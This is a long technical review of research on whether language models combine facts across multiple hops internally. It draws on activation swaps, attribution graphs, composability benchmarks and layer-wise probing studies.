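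Biran and colleagues propose that the failures occur because the first hop sometimes finishes too late for the layers that could perform the second. Back-patching copies a late activation into an earlier layer so that those layers can use the bridge. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. In Llama 3 8B, it corrected 39% at the end of the first hop and 47% at the last token. These rates are upper limits because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. By the same rule, every correct answer stayed correct, which shows only that at least one pair of layers preserved each answer.

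The location of the successful copies is more informative, because copies from upper layers into lower ones worked best at the last token of Llama 2 13B, as the account predicts. But such a copy lets the model repeat part of its computation, which could also help for other reasons, such as strengthening a weak signal.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found a similar division with the logit lens. In the model it examined, the bridge became readable by layer 5 at the position of the first relation, and the probability of the answer rose only in later layers, at the position of the second relation. Readings like these show only the order in which results appear.

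### The attribution graph for Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature contributes to others on a particular prompt. Features are directions in the model's activations that people can often interpret.

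According to the blogger ht0324's review of the paper, the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers treated this as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features inside the model, and they were able to manipulate the Texas step.

The graph describes a replacement model, not Haiku itself. In the replacement model, a large dictionary of features replaces each MLP. The dictionaries imitate the MLPs imperfectly, so the graph has error nodes for whatever they miss. An error node can contribute to "Austin", but it has no label, and part of it could be a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The method also keeps the attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show what "Texas" contributes after attention has moved it to the end of the prompt, but not why attention moved it there.

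The Dallas example is good evidence that a staged route exists, especially because the researchers tested it in the original model. It is much weaker evidence about how much that route contributes to the answer, or about how Haiku handles other questions.

### Swapping the intermediate in Claude models

The July 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested more questions and did not need a replacement model. It used the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to swap one concept for another while the model was running. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6.

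The researchers repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the true intermediate with one chosen at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer matching the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

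The researchers also swapped intermediates that were not facts. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night" with a second line ending in "coming fight". The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". If the swap had only made the model more likely to output "light", it would not have changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning", which suits the new rhyme.

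Another prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B, ending with A, and described the latest outcome as having made the model happy or sad. The model had to repeat its choice if the outcome was happy and switch if it was sad. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping one plan for the other reversed the choice in both cases. With only two possible answers, a single reversal would be weak evidence, but a general bias towards A or B would not easily explain reversals in opposite directions.

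Another prompt was a Chinese request for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English word "big" before the model gave its Chinese equivalent, and swapping "big" for "long" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". This is weaker evidence for an extra step, because the English and Chinese words for the same concept may have similar vectors, in which case the swap might have changed the Chinese output directly.

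### Does the intermediate already contain the answer?

The same objection applies to factual questions, because the vectors for "spider" and "ant" may contain traces of "8" and "6". To test this, the Anthropic researchers compared the usual swap with a direct swap of the answers, such as "8" for "6", over different ranges of layers. If the "spider" vector contains a trace of "8", any activation that contains "spider" also contains some "8". A direct swap would change that trace, so both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

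In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in depth than swapping the answer, taking the median over trials in which the swap succeeded. This indicates that later layers could use the intermediate before the model had produced a usable answer. The vectors for the intermediate and the answer may still share some content, but a trace of the answer cannot explain an effect at depths where swapping the answer itself does little.

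### Adding associations instead of chaining facts

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who reviewed the study at Anthropic's request, considered a subtler alternative. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the word "champagne" might activate a general "Frenchness" direction, while "capital city" activates a direction for capitals. If the vector for Paris is roughly the sum of these two, the model can produce "Paris" by adding them, without first identifying France and then looking up its capital.

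A small example shows what this account predicts. Let the four entries of a vector stand for French, Chinese, capital and country:

France = (1, 0, 0, 1) and Paris = (1, 0, 1, 0)

China = (0, 1, 0, 1) and Beijing = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The prompt supplies "French" and "capital", so the state is (1, 0, 1, 0), which the model reads as Paris. Now swap France for China. The best fit to the state contains 2/3 of the France vector and −1/3 of the China vector. Exchanging these amounts removes one whole France vector and adds one whole China vector:

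(1, 0, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The answer becomes Beijing, although the network never looked up a capital. Swapping Paris for Beijing gives exactly the same result:

(1, 0, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

In this network both swaps change "French" to "Chinese" and nothing else, even in layers where the model has not yet added "capital". So if the additive account is right, swapping the country and swapping the city should work about equally well at every depth.

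Nanda therefore thinks the result from Sonnet 4.5 counts against the additive explanation. Swapping the intermediate was much more effective in layers that probably lie between the computation of the intermediate and that of the answer. But Nanda's group also reproduced the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, where the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda examined. The additive explanation could still hold for those prompts. Nanda does not say how many of these prompts there were, so we cannot tell from this finding how common this kind of processing is.

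Both accounts could be partly right. The 17% gap is a median over many questions, and real vectors need not form the exact pattern in the example. A model might add associations for capitals, where each country relates to its capital in a similar way, and use a lookup for less regular facts. Leg counts are harder to produce by addition, because no single "number of legs" vector can turn "spider" into "8" and "dog" into "4" unless the animals' own vectors already contain those numbers.

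### Three results in one calculation

Arithmetic allows a stricter test of order because one calculation can require several intermediate results. The Anthropic researchers gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it completes correctly with 49. The natural sequence is

4 + 17 = 21, then 21 · 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49

The researchers number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 71 is 71% of the way through the network. They measured 25 layers, evenly spaced about four percentage points apart.

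At the last token, none of the three numbers appeared in the J-lens readings in roughly the first third of the network. All three then rose in rank together until they separated around layer 71. The number 21 reached the top first, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. The order in which the numbers reach the top is better evidence than the early joint rise, because a number can become more prominent before the model has calculated it, perhaps because any number becomes more likely after an equals sign. On the study's scale, a gap of eight is only two measurements. Nanda notes that several real layers may lie between neighbouring measurements, so the boundaries between steps may be less sharp than they appear on the graph.

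The researchers then checked the order with activation patching, without using the J-lens. To replace 21 with another number v, they averaged the residual stream over many prompts whose first sum was v, and subtracted the average for prompts whose first sum was 21:

change = mean(h, when the first sum is v) − mean(h, when the first sum is 21)

They added this change at one layer at a time and checked whether the model switched to the answer that v implies. If v is 30, for example, the answer should be 30 · 2 + 7 = 67. They did the same for 42 and 49.

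| Number replaced by v | Answer that v implies | Where the patch works |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2v + 7 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | v + 7 | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | v | Last few layers |

Replacing 21 had no effect at layers well above or below layer 71. The lack of an effect at higher layers is expected if the computation is staged, because by then the model has already used 21 to calculate 42. A network that computed 49 directly, and produced 21 and 42 only as by-products, would not be expected to show this pattern. Because two different methods agree, the order is also unlikely to be an artifact of the J-lens.

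A related experiment on Sonnet 4.5 showed that the operations the model applies to a number depend on which intermediate result the number replaces. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model answered 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it answered 133, which is 63 · 2 + 7. The vector for 63 was the same both times, so a trace of the answer inside it could not have produced both results.

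Sonnet also seems to combine the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation. The J-lens showed the word "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 · 3 + 7. So the model's steps need not match the symbols in the expression one by one.

The evidence is weaker for some steps than others. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect on Sonnet's answer, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space, the part of the activation that the J-lens can translate into words. The model may add these numbers in several steps or recall 21 as a stored fact. Swapping the final 7 made the corresponding new answer much more likely, but did not make it the most likely answer. In an attribution graph built from J-lens vectors, most of the influence on the output came through unlabelled nodes, so the named numbers are a readable part of a larger computation.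 The unlabelled share was higher than in graphs built from feature dictionaries.

### How much of the effect runs through the J-space

Swapping J-lens vectors can change the model's answer, but the model could also hold the intermediate result in another form that has just as much influence. To test this, the researchers built a separate vector for each intermediate result without using the J-lens. For China, for example, they averaged the residual stream over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediate results. Varying the clues and questions makes the vector less likely to represent one particular clue or answer.

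They split each of these vectors, which they call probes, into a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The sum typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. They then swapped one part at a time on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials with the matching new answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
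| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The J-space part had more than twice the effect of the much larger remainder. Clamping the original intermediate's J-space coordinates removed most of the remainder's effect. This suggests that later layers used the remainder to write the new concept into the J-space, and that the answer depended on what they wrote there.

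The 6% is harder to interpret because the clamp keeps "China" at its normal strength, which supports the original answer as well as blocking the new one. The remainder may have some influence that is too weak to overcome this support. Removing both concepts from the J-space, instead of restoring one, would help show whether it does. The 28% result without the clamp does show that an intermediate can affect the answer when the edit begins outside the J-space.

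### What failed swaps leave open

The swap failed in 30% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 46% on Haiku 4.5. Some of these failures may be due to shortcuts, where the model never uses the intermediate result. But a swap can also fail for other reasons, so the failure rate does not measure how often models take shortcuts.

The intermediate result may be too weak in the J-lens for a swap to work. In the researchers' test of 192 swaps on prompts that named the concept, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words, which had the weakest J-lens signal, succeeded in none of 48. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the new answer often rose in the ranking without reaching the top. Some of these edits were therefore probably in the right direction but too small, which is consistent with the higher success rate at double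 strength.

A concept may also have no single-token name. In a test of 112 swaps, 59 of which involved multi-token names, the J-lens did much worse on those names, while the template lens, which has a vector for each whole word, did not. Using the template lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the nationality the model gave from Russian to German. Swapping the first fragments of the names, "tch" and "beeth", did not work. A researcher with only the J-lens might have concluded that the model did not use the composer's identity.

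A swap can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. *MicroLens* (2026) studies a model in which information about a word has passed from its original position to later tokens by about layer 21 or 22, which the paper calls the handoff. A swap at the original position works only before the handoff, and only in layers where the J-lens can already identify both words. In a prompt asking for opposites, replacing "undue" with "rural" changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. The swap failed at layer 12, where the J-lens decoded both words as formatting symbols.

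For some pairs of words, these limits leave no usable layers. Swapping "comfortable" for "unfold" never produced "fold", because the lens did not rank "comfortable" among its top five words until layer 23, after the handoff. Copying a whole activation avoids this problem. In a prompt whose answer was Moscow, *MicroLens* replaced the vector at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan. Making the replacement at any layer up to 21 changed the model's answer to Tokyo, so the model was still using information at that word's position in layers where a J-lens swap might have failed.

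These examples concern words in the prompt, and the Anthropic researchers usually edited every position, so these limits may matter less in their experiments. A failed swap would be stronger evidence of a shortcut if it also failed at double strength, with a template vector, and in layers below the handoff, and if removing the intermediate result didn't change the answer.

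## Question sets that rule out shortcuts

Researchers can also test for composition by asking questions that a shortcut would probably get wrong. This works even on models whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Researchers have to choose the questions carefully, because many ordinary ones allow a shortcut.

### Composability

Composability is a model's accuracy on multi-hop questions, counting only those whose single facts it knows. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 two-hop questions and first asks about each hop separately. The model knows both facts for 600 of the questions, and answers 240 of those 600 correctly when it has to combine the facts. Then

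composability = 240 / 600 = 40%

Suppose the model also answers 50 of the other 400 questions correctly. Its overall accuracy is then 290 / 1,000 = 29%, a figure that mixes missing knowledge with failure to combine facts. The model may have guessed or used a shortcut on those 50 questions, since it couldn't state one of the facts needed for each.

Composability, the share of multi-hop questions a model answers correctly when it has answered all the component single-hop questions correctly, is often well below 100%. In *Omanic* (2026), it was only about 60% for direct answers.

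A single correct answer, the usual check, is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests each fact in several wordings and requires a correct answer every time. This removed 15% to 44% of the cases that the usual check would have accepted. In the example above, suppose the stricter check removes 100 of the 600 questions, and the model had answered 10 of those correctly. Composability rises to 230 / 500 = 46%, because some of the apparent failures to combine facts were failures to recall them. In the models tested, the usual check overstated the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

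Neither check rules out shortcuts, such as a direct link from Fanta to Atlanta.

### Removing questions with a direct link

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset, which leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also removed questions that a model might answer by guessing or from a partial match, such as when an orchestra's name contains the name of its home city.

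The best models reached a composability of 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. A single average would therefore depend mostly on the mix of questions. It would be 42.5% with equal numbers of each type and 72.5% with nine country questions for every year question.

The high score for countries is good evidence that models can combine facts in a single pass. The cause of the difference is less clear, but training text may combine facts through countries more often than through years. This would fit *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, in which small models trained from scratch could not combine facts about people who had never appeared in composed examples.

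The filter has three limitations. Outsiders can't search the full training data of most commercial models, so they have to estimate which pairs appeared together. A model can also reach the answer by combining several weak clues, none of which links the first entity to the answer by itself. Because the filter discards many ordinary questions, the results don't show how often models take shortcuts on those.

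### Teaching a model invented facts

Invented facts give more control, because no earlier text can link them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* used 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two-hop question for this pair is where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the pairs, training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

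The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on those 243 pairs. All four recalled the separate facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two open models, the correct city was no more probable than an answer taken at random from another question. This strengthens the evidence that they failed to combine the facts, because partial success would have made the correct city more probable even if another city still ranked first.

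Accuracy stayed near chance even when the researchers forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24. Without this step, the model might have stored the second fact in lower layers than the first. But if storage were random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%.

The result changed when only the first fact was invented. Llama 3 8B learned facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then had to name the language's creator, which it could know from its original training. Across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, it recalled over 99% of the first hops and about 65% of the second hops, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it knew the second hop of every question it answered correctly, composability was about 0.20 / 0.65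 = 31%.

No text links Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to Martin Odersky, Scala's creator, which suggests that the model combined the new fact with an old one. The paper goes slightly too far in saying that shortcuts can't explain this, because training may have attached Scala's associations to the name, as in the earlier example of the invented person who keeps a spider.

Models could also combine two invented facts that appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. But when the facts share a training document, the model can learn to predict the final answer directly from the first name, so the design no longer rules out a direct link.

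### Does fine-tuning store facts in an unusable form?

The low scores may partly reflect how fine-tuning stores a fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to say the bridge entity but doesn't put it into the form that the second lookup needs. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a training target. For a person who has become a citizen of Japan, it moves the activation at the end of a phrase such as "her country of citizenship" towards the original model's activation when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Training includes no multi-hop questions.

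In November 2026, Shi repeated the test with one invented fact and one known fact on 1,380 questions. The last column gives accuracy when the question names the bridge entity, which leaves only one hop.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LEGIBLE | Bridge named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 41% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 49% | 67% |

So these models can perform the second hop far more often than ordinary fine-tuning suggests. In a related test on edited facts, 25% to 56% of the models' errors after ordinary fine-tuning or a rival method came from answering with the bridge itself, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

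LEGIBLE trains the result of the first hop directly, so its success doesn't show that models usually form one without that training. It also doesn't explain the failure with two invented facts, because Shi's bridge entities were all real ones that the model had already learned.

### Changing the meaning or only the wording

Perturbation tests make small changes to a question, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing "spins webs" with "makes honey" should change the answer from 8 to 6, while rewording the description of the spider should leave it at 8. Researchers need both kinds of change because a model that ignores the altered words will pass the rewording test, and a model that is confused by any change will stop answering 8 when the animal changes.

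In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this to school mathematics problems. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output). They kept only problems that a model had solved at least once in ten tries without writing any reasoning. Then they either changed one number, which should change the answer, or reworded the problem. The table gives the results for English, also with up to ten tries per problem.

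| Model size | Reasoning written | Old answer after number change | Correct after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | No | 31% | 70% |
| 7B | Yes | 25% | 100% |
| 14B | No | 27% | 86% |
| 14B | Yes | 16% | 100% |
| 32B | No | 32% | 81% |
| 32B | Yes | 20% | 99% |

Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute answers but remember some. The paraphrase results are evidence against memory of exact wording. The number changes are weaker evidence because the score records only whether the model gave the old answer, so a model that produced random numbers would do well. But the scores also overstate memorisation, since about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy on the new answers would be more informative.

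### Removing a fact or replacing the names

When the facts are in the prompt, researchers can delete one and see whether the model still answers correctly. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to each question a model answers correctly, and measures the share of the question's supposedly necessary facts whose removal makes the answer wrong. A two-hop question scores 100% if deleting either fact makes the answer wrong, and 50% if deleting only one of them does. The average for one question of each kind is 75%.

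On MuSiQue, a widely used set of multi-hop questions, the average for three recent models was only 27.4%. Deleting irrelevant text of similar length barely changed accuracy, so the models were not simply reacting to missing text. But a low score doesn't prove that they took a shortcut, because a model might remember the deleted fact from training and still work through both hops.

Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 of these questions with invented entities and added competing paths to wrong answers. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript held in Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote another held in West Museum. Searching only for a museum would not identify the correct answer. On the rebuilt questions, the score rose to 94.4%, while accuracy with all the facts present was still between 68.5% and 83.5%. The models therefore depended on nearly every fact. The study was not designed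 to isolate single-pass answers, so it doesn't show how well the models would combine the facts without written reasoning.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) also replaces answers and bridges with invented ones. Without the passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 7B got no answers exactly right. With the passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51%, compared with 59% on the original versions. But CRiT-QA keeps the real subject of each question, so its passages can contradict what the model learned in training. Some of the drop may come from that conflict rather than from a failure to combine facts.

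### Single-pass results from 2026

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported how well models answered questions about real facts without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues published a broader comparison, *ImplicitHop*, in October 2026. They tested 15 open models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with written reasoning switched off. They built chains of up to six hops from Wikidata, an open database of facts, using relations with only one answer, such as a film's director or a person's year of birth. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked any two non-neighbouring entities in it, or if a later entity appeared in the name of an earlier one.

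The main results cover models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. When these models had to rely on memory, they correctly answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. The researchers had checked that each model knew every fact in the chain, so these figures measure composability.

The models did much better when the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. All three answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Beyond three hops, accuracy fell at different rates. Kimi answered 81% of four-hop questions and 29% of six-hop questions correctly, while DeepSeek was at chance by five hops and Nemotron by six.

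Shi's November results are newer and cover smaller models. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 51% to 54% of 213 two-hop questions about facts they could already recall, and a 14-billion-parameter model answered 61%. The questions came from MQuAKE, where the first entity and the answer often appear together in Wikipedia, so the models may have used shortcuts for some of their answers.

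### Why the numbers differ

Facts in the prompt are easier to combine because the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights. Attention can find the first fact, use the bridge entity to find the second, and copy the answer. When the facts are stored in the weights, each hop needs its own lookup. The gap between 100% and 37–64% on two-hop questions therefore reflects the difficulty of both retrieving facts and combining them.

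Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt under their real names, with real decoys, and accuracy at six hops rose to between 36% and 71%. It was 4% to 29% with invented names and 2% to 6% from memory alone. The models may have used their memory to confirm or skip some steps. But real names also bring back associations between the start and end of a chain, so the higher accuracy is not necessarily evidence of longer reasoning.

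How strictly questions are filtered can affect scores more than model size does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 handwritten chains, including the one from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. On the first wording of the composed questions, each model answered 11 or 12 of the 20 correctly (55% to 60%), which is within the range of much larger models on the filtered Wikidata questions. These similar scores don't show that the small models combine facts equally well, and an estimate from 20 questions is rough. The Wikidata filter is itself looser than the one for SOCRATES, since two entities can appear together in thousands of texts without a direct link in the database.

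Graphs are harder for the models than chains. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues gave the models a random network of 50 to 60 labelled points as a list of connections, with an average of about three neighbours per point. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but named a point exactly two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. In a chain, each step leads to one entity, but here the model has to follow several branches and exclude any point it could also reach in one hop.

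The kind of answer also affects the guessing baseline. In a graph of 55 points with these properties, about 8 points lie two hops from the start and about 13 lie three hops away, so a random guess would be right about 15% of the time for two hops and 24% for three. The models scored between 12% and 24% on three hops, which is no better than chance. In the chain test, picking the end of one of the 17 chains at random would be right only 6% of the time, so Kimi's 29% at six hops is well above chance.

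Suppose a model combines the facts on a share p of questions and guesses on the rest, with a success rate of g. Its measured composability is

c = p + (1 − p) · g, so p = (c − g) / (1 − g)

For the earlier example with c = 40%, a guessing rate of g = 10% gives p = 33%. A frequency prior can make g much higher for questions about countries than for questions about people. Researchers can estimate g by removing the first entity from the question and counting how often the model still answers correctly.

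Repeating the question in the prompt can also help, even though the model still answers in one pass. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the model can't yet identify the spider when it reaches the word "animal". If the prompt contains the question twice, the model can use the whole first copy when it reaches the second "animal". Scores with and without repetition are therefore not directly comparable.

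### What accuracy cannot show

Even a perfect score on shortcut-free questions wouldn't show the order of the model's internal steps. When asked who created Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language, a model could first identify Scala and then look up its creator. It could also recall several creators at once and then use the link to Scala to choose Martin Odersky, as in the recall-and-extract account. Both methods combine the same two facts.

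The mixed layer orders that Liu and colleagues found in *Layer-Order Inversion* all came from questions the model answered correctly, so accuracy can't help distinguish the real orders from noise.

Failures are just as ambiguous. A model that answers "Japan" when asked for a head of state has probably completed the first hop, but it may have done so too late for the second, stored the country in a form the second hop couldn't use, or misidentified what the question asked for. Distinguishing these causes requires measurements inside the network, ideally on questions that have passed the shortcut filters.

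## Where relations between things appear, and what a random network shows

A model can't relate two things before it has represented both of them. If it works in stages, information about each thing should be readable in lower layers than information about how the two are related. For example, a probe should detect that a tractor is a vehicle before it detects that tractors often appear on farms. Researchers have found this order in a small Llama model, but the results are less clear for larger models and other relations.

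### Items before relations in a 28-layer model

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, fed very short texts to Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. To test single items, Bogdan used texts such as "An apple" and trained probes to predict 20 features, such as being edible, that people had listed for 300 objects. The probes were most accurate in layers 2 to 7.

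Bogdan tested relations with 342 object-scene pairs, such as a tractor and a farm. People had rated how likely each object was to be in its scene. The scene came before the object in the text, and a regression predicted the rating from the activations at the object's name. Its predictions were most accurate at layer 11.

In a second test, the probe predicted whether an animal would eat a certain food, and its performance peaked at layer 10. Bogdan trained the probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse. A probe that had only learned to answer yes to "leaf" would have failed, because the correct answer for each food changed between training and testing.

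Analogies involve four items. In "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", swapping the last two items leaves two related pairs but breaks the analogy. Probes distinguished valid analogies from broken ones best between layers 10 and 15, only slightly later than they detected simple relations.

Some of Bogdan's measurements don't fit this order. Past, present and future tense were easiest to tell apart in layers 3 to 5, but simple and perfect tenses became steadily easier to tell apart up to layer 14. Bogdan also added about 100 words of filler after the items and probed the last word of it. All the readings then moved to deeper layers, including those for features of single items. A reading in a deep layer may therefore mean only that the information came from far back in the text.

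The order changed in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Relations and analogies each peaked twice, first in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33. The later peak, at 31% to 41% of the model's depth, is close to the small model's peak at layer 11 (39%). The earlier peak, at 15% to 20%, falls in the range where the small model's single items were easiest to read (7% to 25%). Bogdan suggests that the large model may have one hierarchy for phrases and another for wider context, or that it may return to local relations after taking in the context, but calls both ideas speculation. The comparison covers only one model of each size, and the larger one was also instruction-trained, so size may not be the cause of the difference.

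### Relations that are readable almost everywhere

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used a probe on Pythia 70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to classify pairs of words as synonyms, antonyms, unrelated, a specific term followed by a general one (such as "dog" and "animal"), or the reverse. The five classes were equally common, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In Llama, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 74% for synonyms to 98% for antonyms. The best layer varied between relations and between models in no consistent order, and the confidence intervals for its position were wide.

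Diera and Scherp conclude that most of the signal lies in the middle layers. They rely partly on a centre of mass, which averages the layer numbers l and weights each by the accuracy a_l at that layer:

centre of mass = Σ l · a_l / Σ a_l

The average depth, weighted by probe accuracy, was close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. But a probe with the same accuracy at every layer would give 0.5 as well. Even a steady rise from 60% at the bottom of a 32-layer model to 90% at the top would move the average only to about 0.54. For synonyms in Llama, accuracy averaged 72% over all layers and peaked at 74%, so the curve was almost flat. These results are better evidence that relations are readable at most depths than that they form in the middle layers.

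Surface properties and abstract ones differ more clearly. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) uses "relation" more broadly, to mean the link between a sentence and the answer to a question about it. Its probes used only the sentence to predict how the model would answer a question about the sentence's language, tense, truth or subjectivity. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for language and tense did well from the early layers, while those for truth and subjectivity peaked in the middle layers.

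This pattern is consistent with gradual abstraction, but the peak for subjectivity doesn't show where the model recognises subjective sentences. Llama's answers scored 0.63 on that task, slightly below the 0.64 from always choosing the most common answer. The probe could predict those answers even though many were wrong. Gemma 2 2B gave almost the same probabilities for every sentence when asked about subjectivity, so a probe could match its output while ignoring the sentence. The depth of a peak may also reflect how many words the answer depends on. One word is often enough to identify a language, whereas judging whether a statement is true usually takes several.

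### How a curve can rise without staged computation

Suppose a probe reads the position of "tractor" in "In a farm, a tractor". In the lowest layers, this position contains nothing about the farm. At some later layer, attention copies some information about "farm" to it, and the probe can then learn which combinations of place and object people rated as likely. Its accuracy rises later than that of a probe for "tractor" alone, although no layer of the model has compared the two words. A linear probe can only add up a score for each feature it reads, but this may be enough to predict many of the ratings.

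Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, provide a case in which the model cannot have compared the words. They took nouns from different sentences, so the model never processed the two members of a pair together. Their probe combined the separate vectors e_w and e_v through a matrix W_r, which it learned for each relation r:

score_r = e_wᵀ · W_r · e_v

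With vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had an F1 score of 0.49 at identifying pairs in which one word was a more general term for the other. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct. With random vectors instead, the score fell to about 0.24. The difference of about 0.25 came from how Llama represents each word, but the probe compared the two words.

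Much of the signal may also exist before any transformer layer has run. Cao and colleagues ran the same test with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. After they subtracted the scores for random vectors, fastText averaged 0.16 over the seven classes and Llama averaged 0.24. On antonyms, fastText scored slightly higher than Llama, 0.16 to 0.15. If a transformer starts with similar information, a relation could be readable at every layer without the layers having computed it.

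A probe can also learn the task from its training examples. Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who looked for the link between specific and general terms in BERT, an early language model from Google. The probe's accuracy was above 90% when the specific word in a test pair had appeared in its training data, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. Most of the apparent knowledge of the relation therefore came from the probe memorizing particular words.

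Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can also inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 70% at each of 28 layers, and a researcher tests it on 100 examples. Each measurement then has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 79% on average, and chance alone would determine which layer it was. In practice neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the inflation is smaller, but a narrow peak can still be accidental. As with back-patching, researchers can address this by choosing the layer on one set of examples and testing it on another.

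### Control labels

Control tasks train the same probe on random labels to measure how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself. For example, a researcher could randomly label every pair containing "tractor" as likely and every pair containing "lamp" as unlikely. If the probe reaches high accuracy on new texts with the same words, it can succeed by recognising words. The probe trained on the real labels must then be tested on words that were not in its training examples.

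Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a weaker test, because it removes any pattern that the probe could learn. Valer and colleagues did the equivalent by randomly reassigning the activations to different sentences. When the probe had to identify which of 20 languages a sentence was in, it scored 0.05 with Llama's shuffled activations and 0.98 with the real ones. The gap shows that the probe depended on the activations, but not that the model's layers added anything, since the language can be identified from the words alone.

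### Comparing with random networks

To test what the layers add, a researcher can build a null model by giving the network random weights, running it on the same texts, and training the same kind of probe on its activations. Attention in this network still moves information between positions, and the MLPs still combine what they receive, but the network has not learned to do anything useful with the result. A high probe score must therefore come from the input, the architecture or the probe.

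Suppose that a probe for whether an object belongs in a scene reaches an accuracy of 0.80 on a trained model. Half of the pairs belong together, so chance is 0.50. On random networks with the same architecture, the probe averages 0.74. Then

gain over chance = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30

gain over random networks = 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06

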